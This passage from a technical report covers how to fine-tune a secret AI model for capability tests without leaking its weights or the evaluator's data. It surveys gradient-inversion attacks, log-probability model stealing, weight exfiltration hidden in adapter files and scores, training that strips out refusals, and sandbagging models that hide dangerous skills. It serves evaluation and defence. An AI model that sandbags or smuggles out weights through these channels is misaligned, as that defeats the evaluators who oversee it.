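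File sizes are a less obvious leak. Tinker reports the size of each checkpoint, and the customer chooses the adapter's rank. In the running example, the evaluator could divide 210 megabytes by 2 bytes per parameter and then by the rank of 16 to get about 6.55 million, the total number of rows and columns in all the adapted matrices. Tinker also lets customers choose whether to adapt the attention layers, the feed-forward layers (which include any expert blocks) and the output layer. By switching these on one at a time, the evaluator could work out a separate total for each. An owner should keep the switches, because they let the evaluator adapt the expert blocks without knowing their shape, but should not report file sizes.

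Training settings are harder to divide between the two sides. The owner probably knows which learning rate suits its model but may not want to share it. The evaluator can search for a good value, but this takes extra runs. The owner could also let the evaluator select a secret optimiser by name, but the evaluator would then have to tune it without knowing how it works.

Keeping the owner's software also helps the evaluator, because reinforcement learning on a very large model is easy to get wrong. Such systems often use one program to generate attempts and another to train, and tiny rounding differences can make the two compute different probabilities for the same token. Fireworks, a company that sells fine-tuning, ran the same task with and without this mismatch. The reward stayed high without the mismatch, but with it the reward fell from about 0.9 to below 0.2 around step 20, even though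 the system was discarding about 45% of the tokens to limit the damage. This is one task in a piece of marketing, but it suggests that an evaluator who wrote its own training code for a model it couldn't see could easily get a falsely low score.

An owner could produce the same false result carelessly or deliberately. The log-probabilities in the full version of the reinforcement learning step offer a partial check. Before the first update, the two programs are running the same model, so messages 2 and 4 should contain nearly identical values for each attempt. The slimmer version saves bandwidth and reveals less about the model, but lacks this check.

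### Finding mistakes without seeing the model

Most new training programs contain mistakes, which programmers normally find by looking at what went wrong. When the model is secret, they can try their code on a mock version instead, as the Gemini procedure allows. *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, describes a similar approach in an earlier project, which ended in 2023. Outside researchers studied internal recommendation systems at Dailymotion and LinkedIn using OpenMined's software, which provided synthetic data and let them run their code remotely.

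With a training interface, the mock can be a real public model that accepts the same commands. In Tinker, switching models means changing one line of code. The evaluator can therefore write its whole training loop and test its grader on a public model before using the enclave. If someone else runs the server for the public model, the evaluator should use made-up demonstrations there.

A mock can't show which learning rate suits the real model, whether a batch will fit in memory, or whether the grader can read the real model's style of answer. The first real runs will therefore need some diagnostics. The loss, the size of the gradient and the size of the update would help a lot, and AgentScope's documentation shows TuFT returning all three. Error messages need more care, because an ordinary one can include the data that caused the problem or the name of the hidden function that failed. The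 owner's compartment could instead return a code from a fixed list, such as one for running out of memory and another for a badly formed example.

How quickly the evaluator can fix a mistake depends on the design. If the evaluator changes a shared script or a visible part of redacted code, both sides have to approve the new version. With an interface, the training loop runs in the evaluator's compartment and sends settings as ordinary messages, so the evaluator can change the learning rate or correct the grader without asking the owner to read anything. The owner only has to be sure that the commands are safe in any order and with any settings, and that the evaluator's compartment can release nothing beyond the agreed result.

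## What do gradients and updated weights give away?

How strictly the owner and evaluator must be isolated depends on what each could learn from the gradients and updated weights. An owner who obtained the gradients could often reconstruct the evaluator's demonstrations, sometimes word for word. An evaluator who obtained them would learn the sizes of the model's layers and could start to work out its weights. Updated weights carry much of the same information, and a weights file is also large enough to hide other secrets in.

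### Why a gradient contains the training examples

Most of a language model's weights are in layers that take a list of numbers x, representing one token, and multiply it by a matrix W:

y = Wx

To train the layer, the program works backwards from the loss and computes another list, δ, which shows how much the loss would change with each number in y. The weight in row i and column j multiplies xⱼ and adds the result to yᵢ, so its gradient is δᵢxⱼ. The gradient for the whole matrix is

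G = Σ δxᵀ

where δxᵀ is the table of every number in δ times every number in x, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the batch.

Suppose the batch holds a single token, with x = (2, 3) and δ = (1, −4). The rows of G are then (2, 3) and (−8, −12). Both are multiples of x, so anyone who sees G knows x apart from its scale. In the first layer, x comes almost directly from the token. The owner knows which numbers represent each token in the vocabulary, so it can look up which token the evaluator used.

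A larger batch mixes the tokens together, but the mixture still reveals a lot if the batch has fewer tokens than the layer has inputs. Each layer in the running example has 8,192 inputs, so the lists for 2,000 tokens fill at most a 2,000-dimensional slice of an 8,192-dimensional space. G normally reveals that slice. A token that wasn't in the batch almost never falls inside it, so the owner can test every token in the vocabulary and keep the ones that fit.

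Gradients also leak the correct answers. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed this for models that learn to pick one right answer from a list, as a language model does whenever it predicts the next token. If the model gives option i the probability pᵢ, the gradient for that option's score is pᵢ − 1 when the option is right and pᵢ when it is wrong. Only the right answer has a negative gradient, which identifies it.

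### How much text researchers have recovered

Most of this research concerns federated learning, in which organisations such as hospitals train a shared model by sending gradients to a central server while keeping their data on their own systems. The server is in much the same position as an owner who can see the gradients from an evaluator's demonstrations.

Gradients can reveal the text used to compute them, though people long assumed they were safe to share. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) demonstrated this in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. They started with random text, computed its gradient, and repeatedly adjusted the text to bring its gradient closer to the real one. With BERT, an early language model, about 30 rounds of adjustment produced close copies of the original passages, which came from a conference website.

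This guess-and-adjust method worked poorly on large batches of text. *DAGER* (2024) introduced an attack that tests tokens against the slice instead. It finds the tokens that fit the first layer's gradient, then builds each text one token at a time, checking every extension against the second layer's gradient. This is easy with models that generate text. They represent each token using only the tokens before it, so the attacker can check the start of a sentence without guessing the rest.

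Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, improved the results for batches of long texts. Their attack shortlists tokens from the gradients of separate attention heads and assembles them into fluent candidate texts. It then computes a gradient for each candidate and looks for a small set whose gradients add up to the real gradient.

The table shows how much of the original wording each attack recovered, on a scale from 0 to 100.

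| Attack | Model | Texts in the batch | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| An improved guess-and-adjust method | GPT-2 | 8 short sentences | 9 |
| *DAGER* | GPT-2 | 8 short sentences | 100 |
| *DAGER* | Llama 2 7B | 128 short texts | 98 to 99.7 |
| *DAGER*, rerun by Li and Li | GPT-J-6B | 16 long film reviews | 32 |
| Li and Li | GPT-J-6B | 16 long film reviews | 76 |

Wider models leak more, because a batch can hold more text before the slice fills the whole space. The attack in *DAGER* failed on batches of 64 film reviews with GPT-2, which is 768 numbers wide, but succeeded on batches of 128 with Llama 2, which is 4,096 wide. The Llama 2 attack took over two hours per batch, which is unlikely to deter a government.

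In the running example, a batch of 10 demonstrations has 20,000 tokens, more than twice the width of the layers, so the exact test wouldn't work on it. The test would just barely work on a batch of four, which has 8,000 tokens. But large batches aren't reliable protection. Li and Li recovered most of the text from batches of 16 reviews of up to 512 tokens each, which can total twice GPT-J's width, and some meaningful text even from batches of 128.

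None of these experiments used a trillion-parameter model, and the texts were mostly ordinary English. Demonstrations full of code or chemical names might be harder to reconstruct with a method that favours fluent sentences.

### Why adapters usually leak less

All the results in the table come from gradients for the model's own weights. With LoRA, the layer computes y = W₀x + sBAx, where s stands for α/r, and only A and B have gradients:

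∂L/∂B = s Σ δ(Ax)ᵀ

∂L/∂A = s Σ (Bᵀδ)xᵀ

B starts at zero, so the gradient of A is zero at the first step. The gradient of B is nonzero, but it contains x only as Ax, which reduces the 8,192 numbers in x to 16. After the first update, B is no longer zero, and the gradient of A contains only 16 mixtures of the tokens' full 8,192-number lists for each matrix.

An attacker who relies on the slice therefore needs a batch with no more tokens than the adapter's rank. *DAGER* reports recovering about 95% of the words from batches of four film reviews, but it used a rank of 256 and first trained for three passes to move B away from zero. At rank 16, this test reveals nothing about a batch of 20,000 tokens. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), a paper on image models, similarly notes that training a small subset of parameters gives an attacker less information.

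Some adapters don't offer this protection. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, studied "bottleneck" adapters, small extra layers inserted into the model. One of them sits directly after the layer that turns tokens into numbers, so its gradient shows which words the batch contained. The researchers recovered over 99% of the wording from batches of up to 128 short texts, on models as large as Qwen2.5-7B. Their attack doesn't directly apply to LoRA.

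LoRA can also fail to protect the training text if the attacker supplies the base model, as an owner does. In *MineGrad*, Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) altered a model so that tokens passed through its layers almost unchanged and each column of an adapter's gradient singled out one position in the text. They also chose the adapter's starting values to avoid the usual zero gradient at the first step. With a rank of 4, they recovered 16-token texts almost perfectly. They recovered 98 to 99.8% of tokens from batches of eight texts, and 42 to 52% from batches of 64.

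The altered model is useless for anything else, so an evaluator can guard against this version of the attack by asking ordinary questions before sending any demonstrations. The enclave must then guarantee that nobody swaps the weights. A stealthier attack might pass that check. Sami and colleagues leave this to future work but point to a 2024 attack by Feng and Tramèr on full fine-tuning that preserved the model's performance.

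### What gradients and log-probabilities tell the evaluator

The shape of a gradient reveals the size of its layer. An evaluator can learn much more by choosing its training examples carefully. If it trains on one token at a time, every row of the gradient G is a multiple of the layer's input x, and every column is a multiple of δ, the gradient at the layer's output. LoRA doesn't prevent this once its matrix B has moved away from zero, because a single token's gradient has rank one, which fits within any LoRA rank.

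Anyone who knows what goes into a layer and what comes out can calculate its weights. With x and y for 8,192 independent tokens, the evaluator could solve y = Wx for all 67 million weights in one of the running example's matrices. Just over four demonstrations contain that many tokens. Gradients alone give the lists without their scale, so the evaluator would have more work, but this is the risk Charnock and colleagues warn about. A training interface avoids the problem by never sending gradients to the evaluator's compartment.

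It does return log-probabilities, though, and these reveal something about the last layer. That layer turns a list h into one score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = Uh

z might contain 150,000 scores, but h has only 8,192 numbers, so every possible z lies in a subspace with at most 8,192 dimensions. An evaluator who collects slightly more than 8,192 lists of scores can find the model's width by counting the independent directions among them. The subspace also determines U, except for an unknown matrix that mixes its columns. Converting scores to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from each score in a list, which adds at most one dimension.

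Carlini and colleagues used this method on commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For under $20, they recovered the output layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, up to that kind of mixing, and found that the models were 1,024 and 2,048 numbers wide. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only a few top tokens, but customers could raise the score of any token, so the researchers could push each one into the top few and read its log-probability. OpenAI and Google later changed their services to make the attack harder. The researchers' suggested defences included adding noise to the output and preventing customers from combining log-probabilities with score changes.

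The interface in the running example returns one log-probability at each position in the text, for a token the evaluator chooses. To find the model's width, the evaluator could measure the log-probabilities of about 8,200 tokens in each of 8,200 contexts, or 67 million in total. At 20,000 per step, this would take about 3,400 steps. Thirty runs of 50 steps come to only 1,500, so an owner could block the attack by limiting how many log-probabilities it returns.

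Returning only the total loss is even safer. The evaluator could ask for the loss on a single token, but it would get only one number per step, so it would need 67 million steps.

The owner can also use the losses to test whether the demonstrations come from a dataset it suspects, by running its own model on that dataset and seeing whether the losses match. The losses should therefore be as hard for the owner's staff to access as the demonstrations.

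### What updated weights tell the owner

In the simplest kind of training, each step subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a learning rate η. After several steps, the total change in a matrix is

W_after − W_before = −η Σ G

An owner who has both versions can subtract one from the other to get the sum of all the gradients. In the first layer, this sum lies in the same slice as the individual gradients because the numbers representing each token don't change during training.

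*DAGER* describes a test of this on GPT-2. After 10 passes over 16 film reviews, the researchers recovered 95.4% of the words from the change in the weights alone. Doubling the passes made no real difference, but raising the learning rate fivefold cut recovery to 84.2%. Li and Li also found that substantial information survived several rounds of training.

Reconstructing the evaluator's demonstrations from the adapter in the running example would be much harder, because the adapter has rank 16 and is trained on a million tokens in each pass, and the Adam algorithm rescales every change. But the owner may not need to analyse the weights, since it could attach the adapter to its model and ask the model to perform the task.

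A model trained repeatedly on 500 worked answers may have memorised parts of them. Carlini and other researchers showed in 2021 that prompting alone can extract training data from a large language model. Even if the model never repeats an answer exactly, the owner could see which skills had improved and train its next model to hide them. The owner should therefore have no access to the adapter before the enclave destroys it.

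### What updated weights tell the evaluator

The merged weights, made by adding the adapter to the original model, would be the most valuable file for the evaluator because they are a nearly complete copy of the owner's model. In the running example, the change to each adapted matrix has rank 16 out of a possible 8,192, and the other matrices don't change.

Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen showed how to remove even that change, in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024). They used several LoRA versions of the same model, each of which has the form

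Wᵢ = W₀ + Mᵢ

where Mᵢ is a low-rank change. The method starts with a guess for W₀, such as the average of all the versions. It subtracts the guess from each version and keeps only the low-rank part of the difference as an estimate of Mᵢ. Averaging Wᵢ − Mᵢ over the versions gives a better guess for W₀, and the process repeats. The researchers recovered the original weights of the language model Mistral 7B and the image generator Stable Diffusion almost exactly.

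A careful evaluation would produce many versions of this kind, since its runs all start from the same W₀. The attack also matters to an owner that has used LoRA to make its model safer, because someone with several such versions could recover the model as it was before the safety training.

An adapter on its own doesn't contain W₀ if the software that produced it works as claimed, but malicious software could fill the file with pieces of the original weights instead. At 210 megabytes each, about 4,800 adapters could carry the whole one-terabyte model. Thirty runs with one export each could carry 6.3 gigabytes, which is less than 1% of the model but enough for its entire output layer.

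Saving more often makes this far worse. If the enclave exported the adapter after each of a run's 50 steps, the exports from 30 runs would total 315 gigabytes. Those runs would produce 1,500 checkpoints, and if each also included the 840 megabytes of optimiser state, about 950 of them could carry the whole model.

### Sealing the training in, or adding noise

The most direct remedy is to keep the gradients, optimiser state and adapter in an enclave that neither party's staff can read, and to export none of them. This slows the training and makes mistakes harder to diagnose, but doesn't reduce the quality of the training. The evaluator also has to finish questioning the model before the enclave shuts down, because it can't take the trained model away to check surprising results. The protection depends on the security of the hardware.

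Another approach is to make the numbers less informative. In the usual form of differential privacy, the program shortens any example's gradient gᵢ that is longer than a limit C, then adds random noise to the total. For a batch of n examples, it trains on

(1/n) × (Σ clip(gᵢ, C) + noise)

where the noise has standard deviation σC. This limits how much any one example can affect the result. But the noise does more damage in small batches, because the program divides it by n. With the same σ and C, a batch of 10 demonstrations suffers 100 times as much noise as a batch of 1,000.

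Experiments suggest that noise too weak to harm training may not protect much. When Zhu and colleagues added enough noise to stop their attack, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 45.3%. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) introduced an attack that tolerates some noise by gradually moving each guess towards the slice instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, this attack recovered over 70% of the words at noise levels up to σ = 10⁻³, where the attack in *DAGER* recovered almost nothing.

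Pruning, which discards the smallest parts of the gradient, is a defence that needs less computation. Zhu and colleagues considered it the most effective defence they tried. Chen and colleagues found that adding noise worked better than pruning against their newer attack, but harmed the model too much for practical use.

Differential privacy is also a poor fit for this kind of test because it hides what is unusual about each example, while the model still learns what the examples have in common. If all 500 demonstrations teach the same secret technique, differential privacy won't hide it. Noise strong enough to hide the technique would stop the model from learning the task, and the evaluator would get a falsely low score. The noise also doesn't keep the owner's weights secret during training.

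### Dividing or disguising the model

Several other methods try to reduce how much of the training has to happen inside an enclave, or to do without one.

In *offsite-tuning*, the owner sends the evaluator a smaller, distilled imitation of the model. The evaluator trains an adapter on the imitation and sends it back for use with the real model. The evaluator therefore gets a usable approximation of the owner's model, and the owner gets an adapter that may have memorised the demonstrations. The method is especially unsuitable for detecting sandbagging, because the imitation may not hide its abilities in the same way as the original.

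*Split learning* divides the model's layers between the two sides. In *A Fast, Performant, Secure Distributed Training Framework for LLM*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave the data holder the early layers. The data holder runs its examples through them once and sends the encrypted results to the server's enclave, which trains the remaining layers. In their main experiment with ChatGLM-6B, the data holder kept 24 layers and the enclave trained four. An owner with a secret model would be unlikely to agree to hand over most of it. The owner could move the split much earlier, but the enclave would then have to hold nearly the whole model.

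Frikha, Walha and colleagues (2025), in *ObfuscaTune*, instead disguised the weights. An enclave multiplies the data X by a random matrix R and the weights W by its inverse. An ordinary GPU outside the enclave can then multiply the disguised versions together and still get the right answer:

(XR)(R⁻¹W) = XW

Only about 5% of the parameters of the largest model they tested had to stay inside the enclave. They argue that an outsider can't recover X or W, because infinitely many combinations would give the same results. But the matrices they use are orthogonal, so they preserve lengths and angles. Anyone who has R⁻¹W can calculate the exact angle between any two columns of W. The GPU also sees some intermediate results undisguised. Their method assumes that the cloud provider is curious but otherwise follows the rules, which a hostile state may not do.

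*Cryptographic computation* could replace the enclave. It splits each secret number x into a random number r and the remainder x − r, and each party holds one part. The arithmetic wraps around like a clock, so neither part alone reveals anything about x. The parties compute on their parts by exchanging messages. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning done this way takes about 10 minutes per step for RoBERTa-large, a model thousands of times smaller than the running example. Fifty steps would take over eight hours, and the parties would exchange 48.5 terabytes of data.

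The method in *SecP-Tuning* is about 12 times faster because it never computes a gradient. It adds a block of trainable numbers to the prompt, and the data holder tries different values and keeps those that reduce the loss. But the data holder needs the model's outputs to calculate that loss, so the owner would still have to worry about what the log-probabilities reveal. The method also assumes that both parties follow the protocol, and protecting against cheating would make it considerably slower.

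| Method | Tested on | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Offsite-tuning, tested by Frikha and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy on a question-answering test fell from 32.4% to 19.9%, with smaller losses on three other tests |
| Disguised weights, by Frikha and colleagues | GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters | Little or no loss of accuracy on most tests |
| Split learning, by Huang and colleagues | ChatGLM-6B | 4.33 seconds per example, compared with 0.48 for unprotected LoRA |
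| Cryptographic fine-tuning, in *SecP-Tuning* | RoBERTa-large | About 10 minutes and 970 GB of communication per step |

Split learning would probably be faster today, because Huang and colleagues used enclaves without GPUs. But dividing the model now has less benefit, because whole servers of GPUs can run in confidential mode. Of these options, only a sealed compartment plausibly works for a trillion-parameter model without exposing much of the model or weakening the test. Parties who distrust every chip manufacturer would find cryptography more attractive, but for now they could use it only on much smaller models.

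### How much a score can carry

Even a perfectly sealed compartment has to release a result, which dishonest code could use to send a message. An exact score with 501 possible values carries about 9 bits (log₂ 501), and these add up over repeated runs. The table compares several kinds of result, assuming that each answer in a transcript has 1,500 tokens of about 4 bytes each.

| Result released after each run | One run | 30 runs | Runs needed to carry 1 TB |
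|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | 3 MB | 90 MB | About 330,000 |
| Right or wrong for every question | 500 bits | 1.9 KB | 16 billion |
| Exact score | 9 bits | 34 bytes | 890 billion |
| Score rounded to the nearest 10 questions | 5.7 bits | 21 bytes | 1.4 trillion |

Scores can't carry enough information to leak a large model, but they could leak small, valuable secrets. Two exact scores could reveal a layer's width. Twenty-nine exact scores could carry a 256-bit encryption key, and someone who had already copied the encrypted model file might be able to unlock it with that key. Thirty rounded scores carry only about 170 bits, too few for the complete key.

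Rounding scores to the nearest 10 hides hardly any real information from the evaluator, because if a model gets about half of 500 questions right, chance alone produces a standard error of about 11 questions. Averaging runs reduces the amount of information released more than rounding does. The 30 runs of a careful test cover five tasks on two models, so the enclave needs to release only 10 averages. At 5.7 bits each, they total 57 bits instead of 270.

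Scores can also leak the evaluator's secrets. If the owner could alter its model between runs, it could change the answer to one question and see whether the total went up. The answer key to 500 multiple-choice questions with four options each contains 1,000 bits, so exact scores could reveal it after as few as 112 runs in theory, and probably several hundred in practice. The two sides can prevent this by fixing the original weights for the whole evaluation. They should also set one limit on the information released across all runs, because with only a limit on each run, either side could get more information by asking for more runs.

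## Is it acceptable for the owner to run the training on the evaluator's data?

The evaluator could give its demonstrations to the owner and let the owner do the fine-tuning, which would take much less engineering than building a sealed training interface. Whether this is acceptable depends mainly on the test result. If the trained model does well on questions the owner has never seen, it can do the task, whoever ran the training. If it does badly, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the owner trained it poorly.

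### Two versions of the arrangement

In the open version, the owner sees the data. For the running example, the steps would be:

1. The evaluator sends the owner its 500 demonstrations and a recipe, which specifies settings such as the adapter's rank, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.
2. The owner's engineers convert the demonstrations to their own format, choose any settings the recipe leaves open, and train the adapter on the company's ordinary computers.
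3. The owner lets the evaluator query the trained model. The evaluator asks its 500 test questions and grades the answers.
4. The owner deletes the adapter and the demonstrations.

In the encrypted version, the owner loads its weights and training software into an enclave. The evaluator checks the attestation, then sends the encrypted demonstrations and their key. The owner's software decrypts the demonstrations there and trains the adapter. The evaluator's compartment then runs the test questions and releases only the agreed result. Because the owner's software reads the data, even though the owner's staff never do, the software needs the same confinement as any other hidden code.

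With a training interface, the evaluator's program issues every command. In owner-run training, the evaluator supplies only the data and the recipe, and the owner's software determines how the training runs.

In step 3 of the open version, the test questions pass through the owner's computers, so the owner could record them. The two sides can avoid this by combining the versions. The owner trains the adapter as in the open version, then loads it into an enclave with the original weights for the test, much as Google did with Gemini. This way, the owner sees the demonstrations but not the test questions.

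### Why let the owner do it?

If the owner runs the training, the weights stay where they are, and the owner doesn't have to review or run any of the evaluator's code. Customers of commercial fine-tuning services already accept that the provider can read the training examples they upload.

The owner also knows how to train its own model, so it is less likely to choose bad settings or run into the rounding mismatch that ruined Fireworks' reinforcement learning run. Its private methods may work better than anything the evaluator could write.

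Some owners have already promised to fine-tune their own models for capability tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework, which includes fine-tuning a model to improve its performance on the ability being tested, with resources that match those of people who might misuse it. The reviewers gave the company 75% on this point and noted that it could have said how much computing power it would use. An evaluator who supplies data to such a company is adding to tests that the company already runs.

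### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning study

The fullest public example of an owner doing this comes from August 2025, when OpenAI was about to publish the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b. Anyone could then train the model for harm, so OpenAI's researchers tried to do so first. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker they had in mind as someone with technical skill, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of GPU time who couldn't build such a model from scratch.

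The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero. They then made two specialised versions, one for biology and one for hacking. They trained the biology version to use a web browser, answer public and internal biology questions, and find errors that o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted into laboratory protocols. They trained the hacking version on 264 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model breaks into a system or a file to find a hidden piece of text.

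The researchers kept the training and test material apart. They trained the hacking model on school-level, college-level and ungraded exercises, used a public benchmark called Cybench to decide when to stop training, and saved the professional-level exercises for the final test. They also blocked websites that contained solutions.

| Test | Expert score | The specialised model's result |
|---|---|---|
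| Long questions about creating a biological threat | 20% | Above the experts |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Below the experts |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Below the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on biology knowledge | 80% | Below the experts |
| Professional hacking exercises | None | 3 percentage points below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | None | 0% without hints |

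Wallace and colleagues mainly compared the trained gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below the "High" level of danger in its safety framework. The trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one biology test and scored lower on the others. It generally did slightly better in biology than the other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune those models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. OpenAI went ahead with the release.

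As the first row of the table shows, training was worthwhile because the ordinary version of gpt-oss refused to answer those questions and so scored zero.

Training made almost no difference to hacking performance. Wallace and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that there was little for it to fix. The model had never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands. Training on a stronger model's successful attempts didn't help either, and none of the extra methods they tried added more than four percentage points.

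But a half-hearted training run would have produced the same table. Wallace and colleagues say they might have missed some ability because their training sets were small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, their tools were basic, and they didn't try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had removed from the model's original training data. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss describes the hacking scores as probable "lower bounds".

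### What the outside experts could check

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers saw a draft of the paper, details of the training data, and results from an earlier model that OpenAI trained the same way. They also had a one-hour question session with the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent.

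Some of this advice changed the training. METR (2025) recommended biology data that more closely resembled the test of published protocols, and OpenAI added the protocols with deliberate errors. SecureBio tested the trained model with its own questions. On average, the model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1. This part of the study was closest to the arrangement an evaluator would want, in which the owner trains the model and an outsider supplies the test.

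But the reviewers had limited power. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to changes between drafts of the paper, though METR says its conclusions stayed the same. When METR asked what score would count as High, OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds for biology internally in advance, but didn't disclose them. Neither organisation describes any outsider repeating a training run.

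In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release. They also point out that there is no standard procedure.

By November 2026, at least one Chinese developer, Z.AI, had endorsed worst-case fine-tuning tests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI published jointly with Concordia AI, calls these tests a necessary step before releasing weights and recommends that auditors have full access to the model. The UK AI Security Institute notes that full access allows more rigorous estimates of worst-case harm than testing inputs and outputs. Vetted security partners evaluated Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before its weights became public, but the framework's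 description of the release doesn't mention fine-tuning.

### Why a low score shows little

An owner usually has something to lose from a high score. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal tests of its Astra model, it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the level above High. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI slowed the model's development until it had the right safeguards, which could have delayed the release.

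In this case, the owner reported a result from its own tests that went against its interests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) then classed Astra as Critical when the company released the model on 3 September with stronger protections. Companies with public commitments evidently don't always hide such results. But outsiders see only the results that companies disclose, so they can't tell how typical this case was.

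An owner that wants a low score can get one without falsifying anything. It can choose a low learning rate, adapt the wrong layers, or stop training early, and each choice has an innocent explanation. For example, it can say that it stopped early to avoid memorisation.

Experiments on a related problem show that stopping training early can completely change a conclusion. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) studied defences meant to stop people from training the safety out of a published model. They applied each of six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then trained the defended models on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. They made three passes over the data and measured the models repeatedly during training. All 72 models ended up more harmful than they had started. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models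 finished almost as harmful as the undefended one. One defence held up throughout on one model.

Zloczower and colleagues also cite earlier work by Qi and colleagues, who overturned published conclusions about two defences by changing details such as the random seed, the learning-rate schedule or the data. These experiments measured whether models would comply with harmful requests, so they are only indirect evidence about tests of ability. But an evaluator has no reason to assume that ability tests are less sensitive to such changes.

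*Frontier Lag* (2026) similarly argues that an academic paper's claim about a model's abilities applies only to one test configuration unless the paper specifies how the researchers elicited those abilities. It cites METR's finding that, on some tasks, the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how differently distrust affects high and low scores. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, competent training leads to a high score 90% of the time. If it doesn't, it gets a high score 1% of the time by luck. After a low score, the probability that the model has the ability is

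(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 9%

Suppose there is also a 40% chance that the owner trained the model too badly for the ability to show. A model with the ability then gets a low score 46% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.10).

| | Probability of the ability, if the evaluator trusts the training | If there is a 40% chance of bad training |
|---|---|---|
| After a high score | 99% | 98% |
| After a low score | 9% | 32% |

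### How to make a low score more believable

The two sides can agree on the training settings and computing budget before the run. They can also use a check that Zloczower and colleagues recommend from research on attacks against AI systems, which is to plot the result against the amount of training and see whether doubling the training still changes it. In the running example, the owner could save the adapter after 50, 100 and 200 steps, and the enclave could test each version on a separate set of practice questions. If the score were still rising at 200 steps, the owner would have to continue training. Releasing these scores reveals more information than a single final score, so the parties should count them towards their overall limit.

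The training budget should match the resources of the attacker the test is meant to represent. Thirty runs of two hours each on eight GPUs take 480 GPU-hours, or about $1,400 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. The attacker in OpenAI's study could spend about 700 times as much. A low score on the cheaper test is some evidence of what a hobbyist could do with an adapter, but very weak evidence of what a government could do with stolen weights.

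Using several independent training recipes also helps. The owner, the evaluator and a third party could each write one. The evaluator would then retest the best version of the model on fresh questions and count that score. Choosing the recipes still involves guesswork. Casper and colleagues note that nobody yet knows which training configurations a thorough test needs, and trying every combination would cost too much.

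Finally, the evaluator could have the right to repeat any run it chooses after seeing the results. The owner would have to keep the original weights and software unchanged until then. Repeats would reveal an unlucky random seed or a one-off mistake.

These measures work well against carelessness but much less well against a dishonest owner, because the owner's software carries out every recipe and every repeat and could weaken them all in the same way. An evaluator who takes that possibility seriously also needs technical checks on the training run.

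### What the owner could do with the data

An owner who has read the demonstrations can use them to train later models. This could happen by accident if the files end up in a general collection of training data. A later model might then do well on similar questions without having the wider skill. The owner might also deliberately train a later model to fail at that kind of task.

High scores are generally trustworthy, except when there is this kind of contamination. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI built a new internal version of the test because it was worried about contamination.

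The evaluator can best protect the test by keeping its questions secret and making them different enough from the demonstrations. If the evaluator wrote 1,000 similar tasks and split them at random into 500 demonstrations and 500 test questions, the owner could use the demonstrations to write thousands more tasks like the test questions. Different experts should therefore write the two sets, and the evaluator should use each set of demonstrations only once.

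Replacing the demonstrations is expensive. For its test of unpublished lab protocols, OpenAI asked biologists with PhDs to write down procedures they had used themselves and that weren't available online. The biologists submitted more than 100, and 52 were good enough to keep. Encrypted owner-run training avoids much of this cost because the owner's staff don't see the demonstrations, so the evaluator can reuse them as long as the enclave stays secure.

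Some demonstrations are too dangerous or secret for the open version, and the law may bar a government from sharing classified material with a company. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls some research on assessing dangerous abilities an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share.

An evaluator can sometimes use harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. Most of OpenAI's biology tests were substitutes, such as finding mistakes in ordinary lab protocols. Substitutes are less reliable when a model may be sandbagging, because it may hide only the dangerous skill, as Oak did in the UK institute's auditing game. The evaluator then needs demonstrations of the dangerous task itself and should use the encrypted version.

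### What if the owner rejects some of the data?

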